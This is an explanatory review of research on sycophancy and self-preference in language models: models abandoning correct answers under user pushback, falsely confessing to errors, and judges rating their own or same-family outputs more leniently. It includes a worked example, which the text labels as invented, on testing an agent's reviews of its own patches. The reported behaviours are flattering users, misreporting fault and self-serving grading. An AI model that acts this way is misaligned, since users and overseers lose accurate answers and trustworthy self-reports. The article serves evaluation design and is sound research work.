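Each model became overconfident when it saw its own first answer, although it had learned nothing new. When that answer was hidden, opposing advice made each model underconfident. When Gemma 3 27B saw both its answer and the opposing advice, the two errors nearly cancelled out, so a test of only that condition would make its response to criticism look almost perfect.

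Gemma 3 12B gave opposing advice far more weight than a rational agent would. With two options, an adviser that is right 50% of the time provides no information, so a rational agent would ignore it. When the model's first answer was hidden, it usually switched to this adviser's answer unless its initial confidence was above 0.77. An adviser with 60% accuracy should persuade only an agent whose confidence is below 0.6, but the model's threshold for switching was 0.92. Across all levels of accuracy, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as far after agreeing advice.

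Kumaran and colleagues argue that this imbalance does not fit simple sycophancy, which would also exaggerate the effect of agreement. The opposing advice also came from another model, not the user. But the user passed it on and told the model it could change its answer, so some deference to the user may still have contributed.

Some of the changes happened by chance. GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its answers when its first answer was hidden and the advice was blank, compared with 0.7% when its first answer was visible. A follow-up question alone can therefore change many answers if the model isn't shown its first answer.

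Two further checks support the idea that models favour their own answers. In one, the experimenters told the model that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. It then changed the answer 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). The prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have reduced the model's trust in the answer. In the other, the experimenters asked the model which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and the right one 8.8% of the time, so it was not simply copying the answer it saw.

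The reasoning model o1-preview also changed its answer less often when that answer was visible to it (18.1% of cases) than when it was hidden (42.6%). Kumaran and colleagues could not measure the model's confidence.

### The same argument as a rebuttal and as an option

In ordinary use, the objection comes from the user and the model's own answer is visible. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, compared this situation with one in which the same model judges the two answers side by side. They tested eight models on questions from five multiple-choice collections, using only questions that another model had answered differently. Each model had answered about half of its questions correctly, and where it was wrong, the opposing answer was always correct.

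In the rebuttal condition, the model received the other model's full reasoning in a follow-up user turn and had to assess it. In the judging condition, it received both answers in a single prompt and had to judge which was more accurate.

| Model | Right answers abandoned: rebuttal | Right answers abandoned: judging | Wrong answers corrected: rebuttal | Wrong answers corrected: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
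| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | 80.6% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |
| Average of all eight | 45.2% | 31.1% | 66.4% | 55.7% |

On average, the share of right answers that models abandoned was 14 percentage points higher in conversation, and the share of wrong answers they corrected was 11 points higher. They yielded more often but were slightly worse at choosing when to yield. GPT-4o mini was the exception. It kept both right and wrong answers more often in conversation, as one would expect if self-favouring were the stronger influence.

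These differences show only the net effect of self-favouring and sycophancy. Moving to a conversation makes the first answer look like the model's own, which can trigger self-favouring, and turns the other argument into a user's objection, which can trigger sycophancy. If both biases were strong but equal, they would cancel out and the model would behave the same in both conditions.

Models responded to the quality of the arguments. Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash score both sides' reasoning out of 25 in 319 cases. Successful rebuttals scored 0.9 points higher than the original reasoning on average, while unsuccessful ones scored 2.6 points lower.

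The wording of the objection mattered even more. The last column below is *w* / (*w* + *c*), calculated from the two columns before it. If the model was right in more than that share of the challenged cases, the objection lowers its accuracy.

| How the model met the other answer | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side judging | 31.1% | 55.7% | 64% |
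| Full reasoning, with a request to assess it | 45.2% | 66.4% | 59% |
| Answer only, with a request to assess it | 16.4% | 31.7% | 66% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 60% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 55% |

Models yielded 84.5% of the time to the blunt statement "The answer should be C", but only 24.1% of the time to a formal prompt that gave the same answer. Neither prompt included an argument. Kim and Khashabi attribute the higher rate to the blunt statement's casual, assertive style. However, models given the formal prompt were also told to consider their earlier analysis, and a model may read "The answer should be C" as an instruction rather than an opinion.

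Kim and Khashabi recommend that users who want to correct a model present the disagreement as an evaluation in a new session. This worked best when half of the model's answers were wrong. If 80% had been right, and the yielding rates had stayed the same, side-by-side judging would have lowered accuracy from 80% to 66%, and telling the model "The answer should be C" would have lowered it to 38%. The actual drops would probably be smaller, because a model that is usually right is likely to be more confident in its answers.

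### Objecting again and again

Users often repeat an objection, and a model that resists once may give in later. SYCON-Bench, which Hong and colleagues released in 2025, measures this over five turns. It records how often a model gives in and the turn at which it first does so, called the Turn of Flip.

*Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (Schessl, 2026) analysed 7,800 conversations from the benchmark, with up to 17 older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, models gave way in 33.8% of debates, 65.9% of conversations built on a false premise, and 76.4% of those in which the user pressed a stereotype. Models differed widely in the debates, where Anthropic's gave way in 16% and Google's Gemma models in 63%. In the other two settings, the topic mattered much more than the model.

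Some of these percentages include cases where the model did not abandon an answer of its own. In the debates, the model defends a position supplied by the benchmark. In the false-premise conversations, the turn count starts at zero, so a model that accepts the premise in its first reply appears to count as having flipped, even if it never detected the error.

The scoring is also uncertain. GPT-4o decided whether a model had given way, and Schessl compared its decisions with those of Claude Haiku 4.5 on 50 conversations from each of two settings. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.88 on the debates but only 0.36 on the false premises, so the 65.9% could be quite different with another judge.

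In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, with four system prompts. One had no special instructions, and another told the model to put accuracy first and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. The other two made it mildly or strongly sycophantic. A simulated user then repeatedly challenged its answers to questions about common misconceptions.

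| System prompt | Accuracy on general questions, no challenge | Accuracy on misconceptions after repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The prompts barely changed the model's accuracy when nobody challenged it, so the differences in the last column probably come from how it responded to pressure. Counting changed answers would have been misleading here too. With the accuracy-first prompt, the model had changed its answer on at least 29% of questions by the second recorded turn, but its final answer was wrong on only 18%, so on at least 11% of questions it changed its answer and still ended up right.

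The simulated user argued for incorrect views, so a model that never changes its answers would score well on this test, as it would on SWAY and the Pander Score. The test can't show whether the accuracy-first prompt improves judgement or just makes the model less likely to change any answer unless the simulated user is also right some of the time.

Naveed and Fain also had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, people gave the accuracy-first version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version with no special instructions. They also found it less respectful. These results suggest that user ratings would be a poor way to choose a model that stands by correct answers. They do not show that people prefer wrong answers, because participants were not rating factual accuracy and the prompts changed the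 model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree.

### Admitting errors, real and imagined

Changing an answer is different from admitting fault. The coding agent can adopt the user's diagnosis without acknowledging a mistake, or apologise and then repeat its own diagnosis. The experiments above counted changed answers, so they do not show how often models confess to errors they did not make or deny real ones.

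Researchers give inconsistent accounts of how models respond when a user says they are wrong. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) write in *Who's Sorry Now* that chatbots will take responsibility for anything that displeases the user, without pushing back. Kim and Khashabi noticed in their conversation logs that models seldom apologised but distorted or dropped their original reasoning to fit the user's answer. Neither paper gives a count. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in 94 of 100 failures involving a human user, but those failures were ambiguous by design, so we can't tell which of its verdicts were false.

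A direct test needs accusations that the experimenter knows to be true or false. Suppose the coding agent has access to 100 logs, each recording the disappearance of an important file. The agent deleted the file in 50 cases, and a scheduled clean-up job deleted it in the other 50. The user accuses the agent each time.

| | Agent admits | Agent denies |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent deleted the file** | 48 | 2 |
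| **Clean-up job deleted the file** | 40 | 10 |

The agent admits 96% of its real errors, but it also confesses to 80% of the deletions it had nothing to do with. Only 48 of its 88 admissions (55%) are true, so a user learns almost nothing from a confession about whether the agent was at fault. Its denials are more informative, since 10 out of 12 are true. Training a model to report its own misconduct could make its confessions even less informative if the training also led to more false confessions.

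Asking a neutral question, such as "What happened to the file?", would show how much the accusation contributes to the agent's self-blame. If the agent blames itself just as often without being accused, pressure from the user is not the cause.

The explanation needs a separate check, because a true admission can come with an invented cause. The agent might correctly say that it deleted the file, but claim it misread the file's name when the log shows it cleared the whole folder. If the agent cannot see the log, the accurate reply is "I don't know". A test that allows only "yes" or "no" would force it to guess, and then count the guess as a confession or a denial.

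### What people want from an apology

Ashktorab and colleagues studied which apologies people prefer. In an online experiment, 162 participants read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. The chatbot got the time of a booking wrong, cited an article that did not exist, or suggested nursing and teaching to Alice because she was a woman. Participants then chose between pairs of apologies that the researchers had written:

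| Type | What followed "I'm sorry" when the booking time was wrong |
|---|---|
| Rote | Only the corrected time |
| Explanatory | The chatbot had not accounted for the time zone |
| Empathic | The mix-up might have caused confusion and inconvenience |

The correction was the same in all three versions. Participants preferred the explanatory apology overall and for the booking error. For the biased career advice, they preferred the empathic one. For the invented article, they showed no statistically significant preference, even though many considered it a serious error.

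About half of the reasons people gave for choosing an explanatory apology mentioned the explanation. But when people rejected one, 12.4% of their reasons were that it made excuses or shifted the blame. This was a particular problem when the chatbot apologised for biased advice by referring to stereotypes in its training data. That explanation may well be accurate, but some participants saw it as avoiding responsibility.

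Most participants did not hold the chatbot responsible. On average, they rated its control over its actions and responsibility for them at 2.53 out of 7. In their comments, 39.5% described it as a program that only follows its code, 30.8% pointed to the people who build or use it, and 30.3% said that a machine without consciousness cannot be accountable. People can therefore want an apology from a chatbot while thinking that someone else is to blame.

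The study measured satisfaction, and participants had no way to check whether an explanation was true. No version gave a false explanation, left out the apology or had the chatbot correctly deny that it had made a mistake. Each conversation ended with Alice accepting the correction and thanking the chatbot, which may have made all the apologies seem more successful.

An explanation can satisfy people without identifying a cause. After inventing the article, the chatbot explained that it generates text from patterns in its training data without checking it in real time. That is also true when it answers correctly, so it does not explain why this citation was wrong. If the coding agent says "I'm sorry, I should have been more careful", it hasn't identified a cause either. "I set a five-second limit, and the query takes eight seconds" may sound colder, but the user can check it against the log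 and fix the problem.

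## Running a test and arranging a fair review

One test can't establish whether a coding agent favours itself in general, because a model can be fair in one kind of judgement and biased in another. A narrower question is whether the agent rates its patches as more correct when it appears to have written them. This specifies the judgement, the scale and the comparison. The conclusion should be limited to patch ratings, since a bias there is poor evidence of how the agent would divide the blame for a timeout.

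### Building the comparison

The experimenter next writes matched pairs of prompts that differ only in the feature under test. Here that feature is the patch's place in the conversation, so both prompts must contain the same patch, bug report, rating scale and other information, such as any error message.

The test should use patches the agent has just written, because a stored collection can hide the bias. Neither prompt should name an author unless the test is about author labels. In that case, the experimenter assigns the labels at random, so that many are false, and avoids brand names.

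If the agent compares two answers, it should see each pair in both orders. In *Who Judges Matters*, four judges from different model families picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places, and the Gemma 2 judge did so in 78.8%. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability *p* each time, its two verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. Random inconsistency therefore cannot explain Gemma's figure, and it must often have been choosing by position. The usual remedy is to count a pair as a tie if the verdict changes with the order, which removes the effect of position but also discards any real preference in that pair.

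Each prompt should be run several times to show how much the ratings vary when nothing changes. In *Bloom*, a report on a tool that generates behavioural tests, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) ran 50 scenarios five times each. Scores were stable in scenarios that nearly always or nearly never produced the tested behaviour, and varied most in those with middling averages, so borderline patches will probably need the most repeats.

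Changing the format can also change a model's ratings regardless of who wrote the work, so the test needs a control in which the model has nothing of its own to favour. For ratings, the user can post another model's patch and ask for a verdict in the same message or a later one.

For choices between answers, the control consists of pairs that don't include the judge's own work. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, built one for 20 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the models' answers to 100 requests, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. Its bias was

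A model's self-favouring can be measured as the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times, minus the share of control pairs in which it chose a preselected answer both times.

LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured other models' answers.

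The baseline removes less than Yang and colleagues claim. Either answer in a control pair can be the preselected one, so the baseline is half the share of pairs that the judge decides consistently. Subtracting it accounts for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the answers, but does not remove the effect of other general preferences, such as a preference for long answers when the judge's own answers are long. Where right answers exist, replacing the judge's wrong answers with other models' wrong answers, as Roytburg and colleagues did, is a better control.

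Ground truth, such as a set of tests or a server log, shows which of two conflicting ratings was closer to the facts. Where there is none, people can judge quality, but this is expensive. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human scoring would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. With model scoring, however, the two models' preferences affect which answers count as equal in quality. As a check, three experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality. Their groups agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs, most of which were deliberately difficult.

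The report should give both kinds of error. A reviewer that approves fewer faulty patches may simply be rejecting more of everything.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The coding agent writes one patch for each of 100 bugs, and hidden tests show that 60 patches work and 40 are faulty. The agent rates each patch from 0 to 10, five times in a fresh context and five times in a follow-up to the conversation where it wrote the patch, for a total of 1,000 ratings. In each context, the developer approves a patch if its five ratings average at least 7.

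| | Fresh context | Follow-up question | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of working patches | 8.0 | 8.2 | +0.2 |
| Average rating of faulty patches | 4.0 | 5.5 | +1.5 |
| Average rating of all patches | 6.40 | 7.12 | +0.72 |
| Faulty patches approved (out of 40) | 6 | 14 | +8 |
| Working patches rejected (out of 60) | 9 | 6 | −3 |

To find the margin of error, the developer subtracts each patch's average rating in the fresh context from its average in the follow-up. These 100 differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of their mean is 1.5/√100, or 0.15, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.72 ± 0.30, from 0.42 to 1.02.

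The calculation uses 100 differences, one per patch, rather than all 500 pairs of ratings, because the five ratings of each patch are not independent. Treating all 500 pairs as independent would shrink the margin to about ±0.17 and make the result look more certain than it is.

The repeats also show how much of the uncertainty comes from random variation between runs. Suppose ratings of the same patch in the same format have a standard deviation of 1.0. The variance of the differences is 1.5², or 2.25, and random variation contributes 2 × 1.0²/5, or 0.4, of that. The other 82% reflects real differences in how much the patches' ratings changed. Testing more patches would therefore narrow the interval more than running each prompt more often, which would help only slightly.

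At the approval threshold, the follow-up approved nine faulty patches that the fresh context rejected, and rejected one that the fresh context approved. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The follow-up also rejected three fewer working patches, but total wrong decisions still rose from 15 to 20. The increase matters more if merging a faulty patch does more harm than rejecting a working one.

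For the control, the agent rates 100 patches by another model, with the same mix of working and faulty ones. The user posts each patch and asks for a rating immediately in one version and in a later message in the other. The later ratings are 0.10 points higher (−0.14 to 0.34). Subtracting this leaves 0.62 points (0.24 to 1.00) that the delay alone does not explain. The developer can conclude that the agent is more lenient when the conversation presents a patch as its own, especially if the patch is faulty. To test whether it matters that the agent wrote the patch, the developer would need a third set, with another model's patches in the assistant turn.

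If the control patches had risen by 1.30 points instead, the follow-up format would have made the agent more lenient towards everyone's patches, and its own would have gained 0.58 points less than a stranger's. The same 0.72-point rise in its own patches' scores would then be evidence that the agent was relatively hard on itself. A developer without the control would have reported self-favouring in both cases.

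The advice would only partly change. A fresh context would still be better, because the agent would approve 6 faulty patches there and 14 in the follow-up. But asking the agent to review another model's patches in follow-up questions would not solve the problem, since it would be lenient with those too.

### What each remedy removes

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
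| Fresh context | Signs in the conversation that the model wrote the work | Faults that the model cannot recognise in anyone's work | Reading the material again |
| Hidden authorship | The effect of names and labels | Recognisable style and the work's place in the conversation | Almost none |
| Structured scoring | Some of the influence of a general impression | Most of the bias in some judges | Longer prompts and replies |
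| A different model as judge | The judge's link to its own work | Preference for related models, and the new judge's own weaknesses | Access to a second model |

Review in a fresh context has the best evidence behind it, because Khullar and colleagues found that models distinguished good patches from bad ones much better there than when reviewing their own work in the same conversation. A fresh context doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks, which may be why Song found no significant gain in catching planted errors. The new conversation also needs to include the user's instructions, because a reviewer that doesn't know the user asked for a strict five-second limit may reject a patch for imposing one.

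Hiding authorship is worth doing because it is so cheap, but the effects of labels on ratings were mostly small.

Structured scoring replaces one overall verdict with several narrower ones. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better of two answers separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won most of the five choices won overall. Asking specific questions, such as which answer is more accurate, is meant to reduce the influence of a familiar style.

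Yang and colleagues tried this on four judges with a strong bias towards their own answers, and report that it reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, which implies an average reduction of only about 10% to 19% for the other three, depending on how the paper calculated the overall figure. Asking judges to explain their reasoning before giving an overall verdict sometimes increased the bias slightly. When the answers differed greatly in quality, the judges reportedly remained about as good as before at picking the better one.

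The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper describes the baseline inconsistently. In one passage, judges choose between two answers with a single letter, while in another they score each answer separately. If the second description is right, some of the gain may come from placing the answers side by side. The test also left out judges that undervalue their own work, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it does not show whether the method makes those judges fairer.

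### Why a judge from the same developer may not be independent

A developer who wants a second opinion on Claude's work might ask another Claude model. That model may have learned from similar data and may prefer similar answers, even though it didn't write the work.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, looked for this preference in nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families. Each model answered 596 questions and summarisation requests and scored all nine models' answers. Three trained people also scored every answer on qualities such as completeness and factual accuracy. The researchers then fitted a model of the form

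score = judge + β × human + γ × self + λ × family + quality.

This model resembles Chae and colleagues', but it uses the average human score to measure how good each answer is, and β measures how closely the judge follows that score. The judge adds γ to the scores of its own answers and λ to those of answers by other models from its family. A final term allows for differences between the qualities being scored. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, so when people score two answers at 0.5, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to another model's.

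The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, gave extra credit to both older Claude models. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference. The measured self-bias was about 0.02 on a scale that ends at 1, which can still change a ranking because most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.

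This method depends heavily on the human scores. If the judge's scores reflect a real difference in quality that people overlooked, the regression will count the judge's accuracy as bias. The three raters gave identical scores 81% of the time, but mostly because high scores were so common, and their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.28. A judge that scores long answers higher than people do could also appear biased, though controlling for length barely changed the results. Replacing the human raters with judges from other model families didn't change the results much either.

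*Who Judges Matters* needs no quality score because it holds the candidate fixed and changes the judge. Judges from four open-weight families compared answers to 194 prompts, and none judged its own answers directly against those of another copy of itself. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would confuse bias with quality, since strong answers win votes from every judge. By that measure, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16.0 points and the Yi judge −0.4, but these scores closely followed the quality of each family's answers (a correlation of 0.95).

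The table below instead compares how much support different judges gave the same candidate. If a pair is split evenly between two candidates, each gets 50%.

| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
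| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(The last difference comes from unrounded figures.) Yi no longer looks impartial here, because as a judge it gave its own answers about half of the vote, while the other judges gave them much less. On a smaller set of pairs with agreed human verdicts, adding those verdicts to the analysis did not reduce the effect.

Familiar wording may explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. That text was about twice as predictable to the judges, per token, as other text. Controlling for predictability reduced the same-family effect by 61%, although the study could not show that predictability caused the effect.

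The effect can change decisions. When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a panel with judges from all four families. Some of these changes probably reflect ordinary disagreement between judges, since removing a family from a balanced panel also changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes.

The two studies give good reason to choose a reviewer from another developer, or to use a panel in which no model family dominates. They tested older models, mostly on general questions, so the size of the preference in current coding agents is unknown. The reviewer's skill also matters, because an unrelated model that misses half of the faults is a worse choice than a related one that misses a tenth and scores models from its own family a few points too high.

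### Changing the model

Researchers can also intervene on the judge itself. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's internal activity while it runs. One way to find the vector is to average the model's activity for biased verdicts and for unbiased ones, then subtract one average from the other. Another is to adjust the vector step by step until the model gives the desired verdicts.

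The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. Three unrelated models decided by majority vote which summary was better, and so which of the judge's votes for itself were justified. The table gives the share of each kind of vote that an intervention reversed. An ideal intervention would reverse every vote in the first column and none in the others.

| Intervention | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
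|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on preferred verdicts | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Vector from averages, authorship hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Vector from averages, authorship shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Adjusted vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Adjusted vector, authorship shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |

The 97% is therefore misleading on its own. The vectors built from averages mostly made the judge vote against its own summaries, regardless of their quality. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts, of which 20 are unjustified votes for itself, 40 are justified votes for itself and 40 are correct votes for the rival. It is right 80 times. With authorship hidden, the adjusted vector would correct about 19 verdicts and make about 39 correct ones wrong, leaving about 61 correct. Retraining would correct about 10 and make about 8 wrong, leaving 82 correct.

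Reminding the judge about self-preference in the prompt reversed none of its unjustified votes. According to the same table, it reversed 100% of the justified votes and 88% of the correct votes for GPT-3.5. These figures would make more sense as the shares of votes that stayed the same, so they may be an error. The experiment covered one small judge, one rival and one collection of articles. It is good evidence that steering can shift a judge's votes, but no reason to use these vectors in a real review.

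OpenAI has tried to train models to report honestly on their own behaviour in what it calls confessions. Khullar and colleagues list confessions among the monitoring methods that implicitly present the work as the model's own, the condition in which they found self-attribution bias. Training could correct that bias towards leniency or make the model too harsh on itself, so a fair test would count false confessions as well as missed errors. It would also have the same model review the same record in a fresh context, to see whether the confession was more accurate than an ordinary review.

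### What developers test before release

Anthropic publishes several relevant tests in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, lists honesty and sycophancy among the subjects of its evaluations. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes that sycophancy has improved markedly since Sonnet 4.6, but expresses a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. The term seems to refer to the opposite error, in which a model discourages users more than the facts justify.

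The published tests of self-preference compare different things:

| Test | What it compares | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview card | Ratings of a transcript with and without a statement that Claude wrote it | Access to the model and the same transcripts |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 card | How often a model picks an option when it is tied to the model and when it is not | Access to the model and the same choices |
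| Bloom | No matched comparison; a judge scores how strongly each reply favours the model | Access to the models; the code and settings are public |

According to *Section 4b*, Claude Sonnet 4.6's bias on the first of these was between those of Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. The test isolates the effect of a label, so it could miss a bias that appears only when the model reviews its work in the same conversation.

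Bloom automates the whole process. A user describes a behaviour, and one model works out what to look for, invents scenarios, plays the user and scores the replies from 1 to 10. In a test of self-preference, the tested model might be shown several research abstracts of similar quality, told that it wrote one of them, and asked which is best. The published result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

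In December 2025, Anthropic released Bloom results for 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4.5 showed self-preference in 43% of conversations, and most GPT models in 53% to 61%. A separate test measured "delusional sycophancy", in which a model encourages a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. The rate was 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 2% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

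The 43% doesn't measure excess votes, because a fair judge choosing among three equally good abstracts would pick its own a third of the time. A single conversation can't show whether that choice was fair. The Sonnet 4.5 card's method handles this better because it measures the change when an option becomes the model's own. Gupta and colleagues found that Bloom nevertheless ranked four Claude models in the same order as the card, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased under nearly all the settings they tried, but the order of the other three changed considerably depending on how much the evaluating model reasoned.

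A model may also score lower on bias without judging more fairly. More reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4's measured bias, mainly because the model more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. Declining is reasonable, but a developer who needs a decision would still have to find another judge.

Claude Opus 4.1 ran every stage of the published Bloom tests and was told which model it was testing. Since Claude judges have favoured other Claude models in other studies, the low scores for Claude models need an independent check. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and compared their labels with the scores from several judge models. Opus 4.1's scores had the highest correlation with the human labels, at 0.86, compared with 0.47 for GPT-5. This supports the choice of Opus 4.1, but they had used Claude's mistakes to refine the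 judge's instructions. An overall correlation can also hide a small, consistent bias towards one model family.

The concern extends beyond Bloom. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, relays commentator Peter Wildeford's complaint that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models did too much of the work of evaluating Opus 4.6. With Bloom, at least, outsiders can test whether this matters by giving the same transcripts to judges from several developers, hiding the tested model's name where the task allows it, and having people label a random sample from each model family. If Claude judges favour Claude's transcripts over other models' transcripts more than the other judges do, the published ranking partly reflects the choice of judge.
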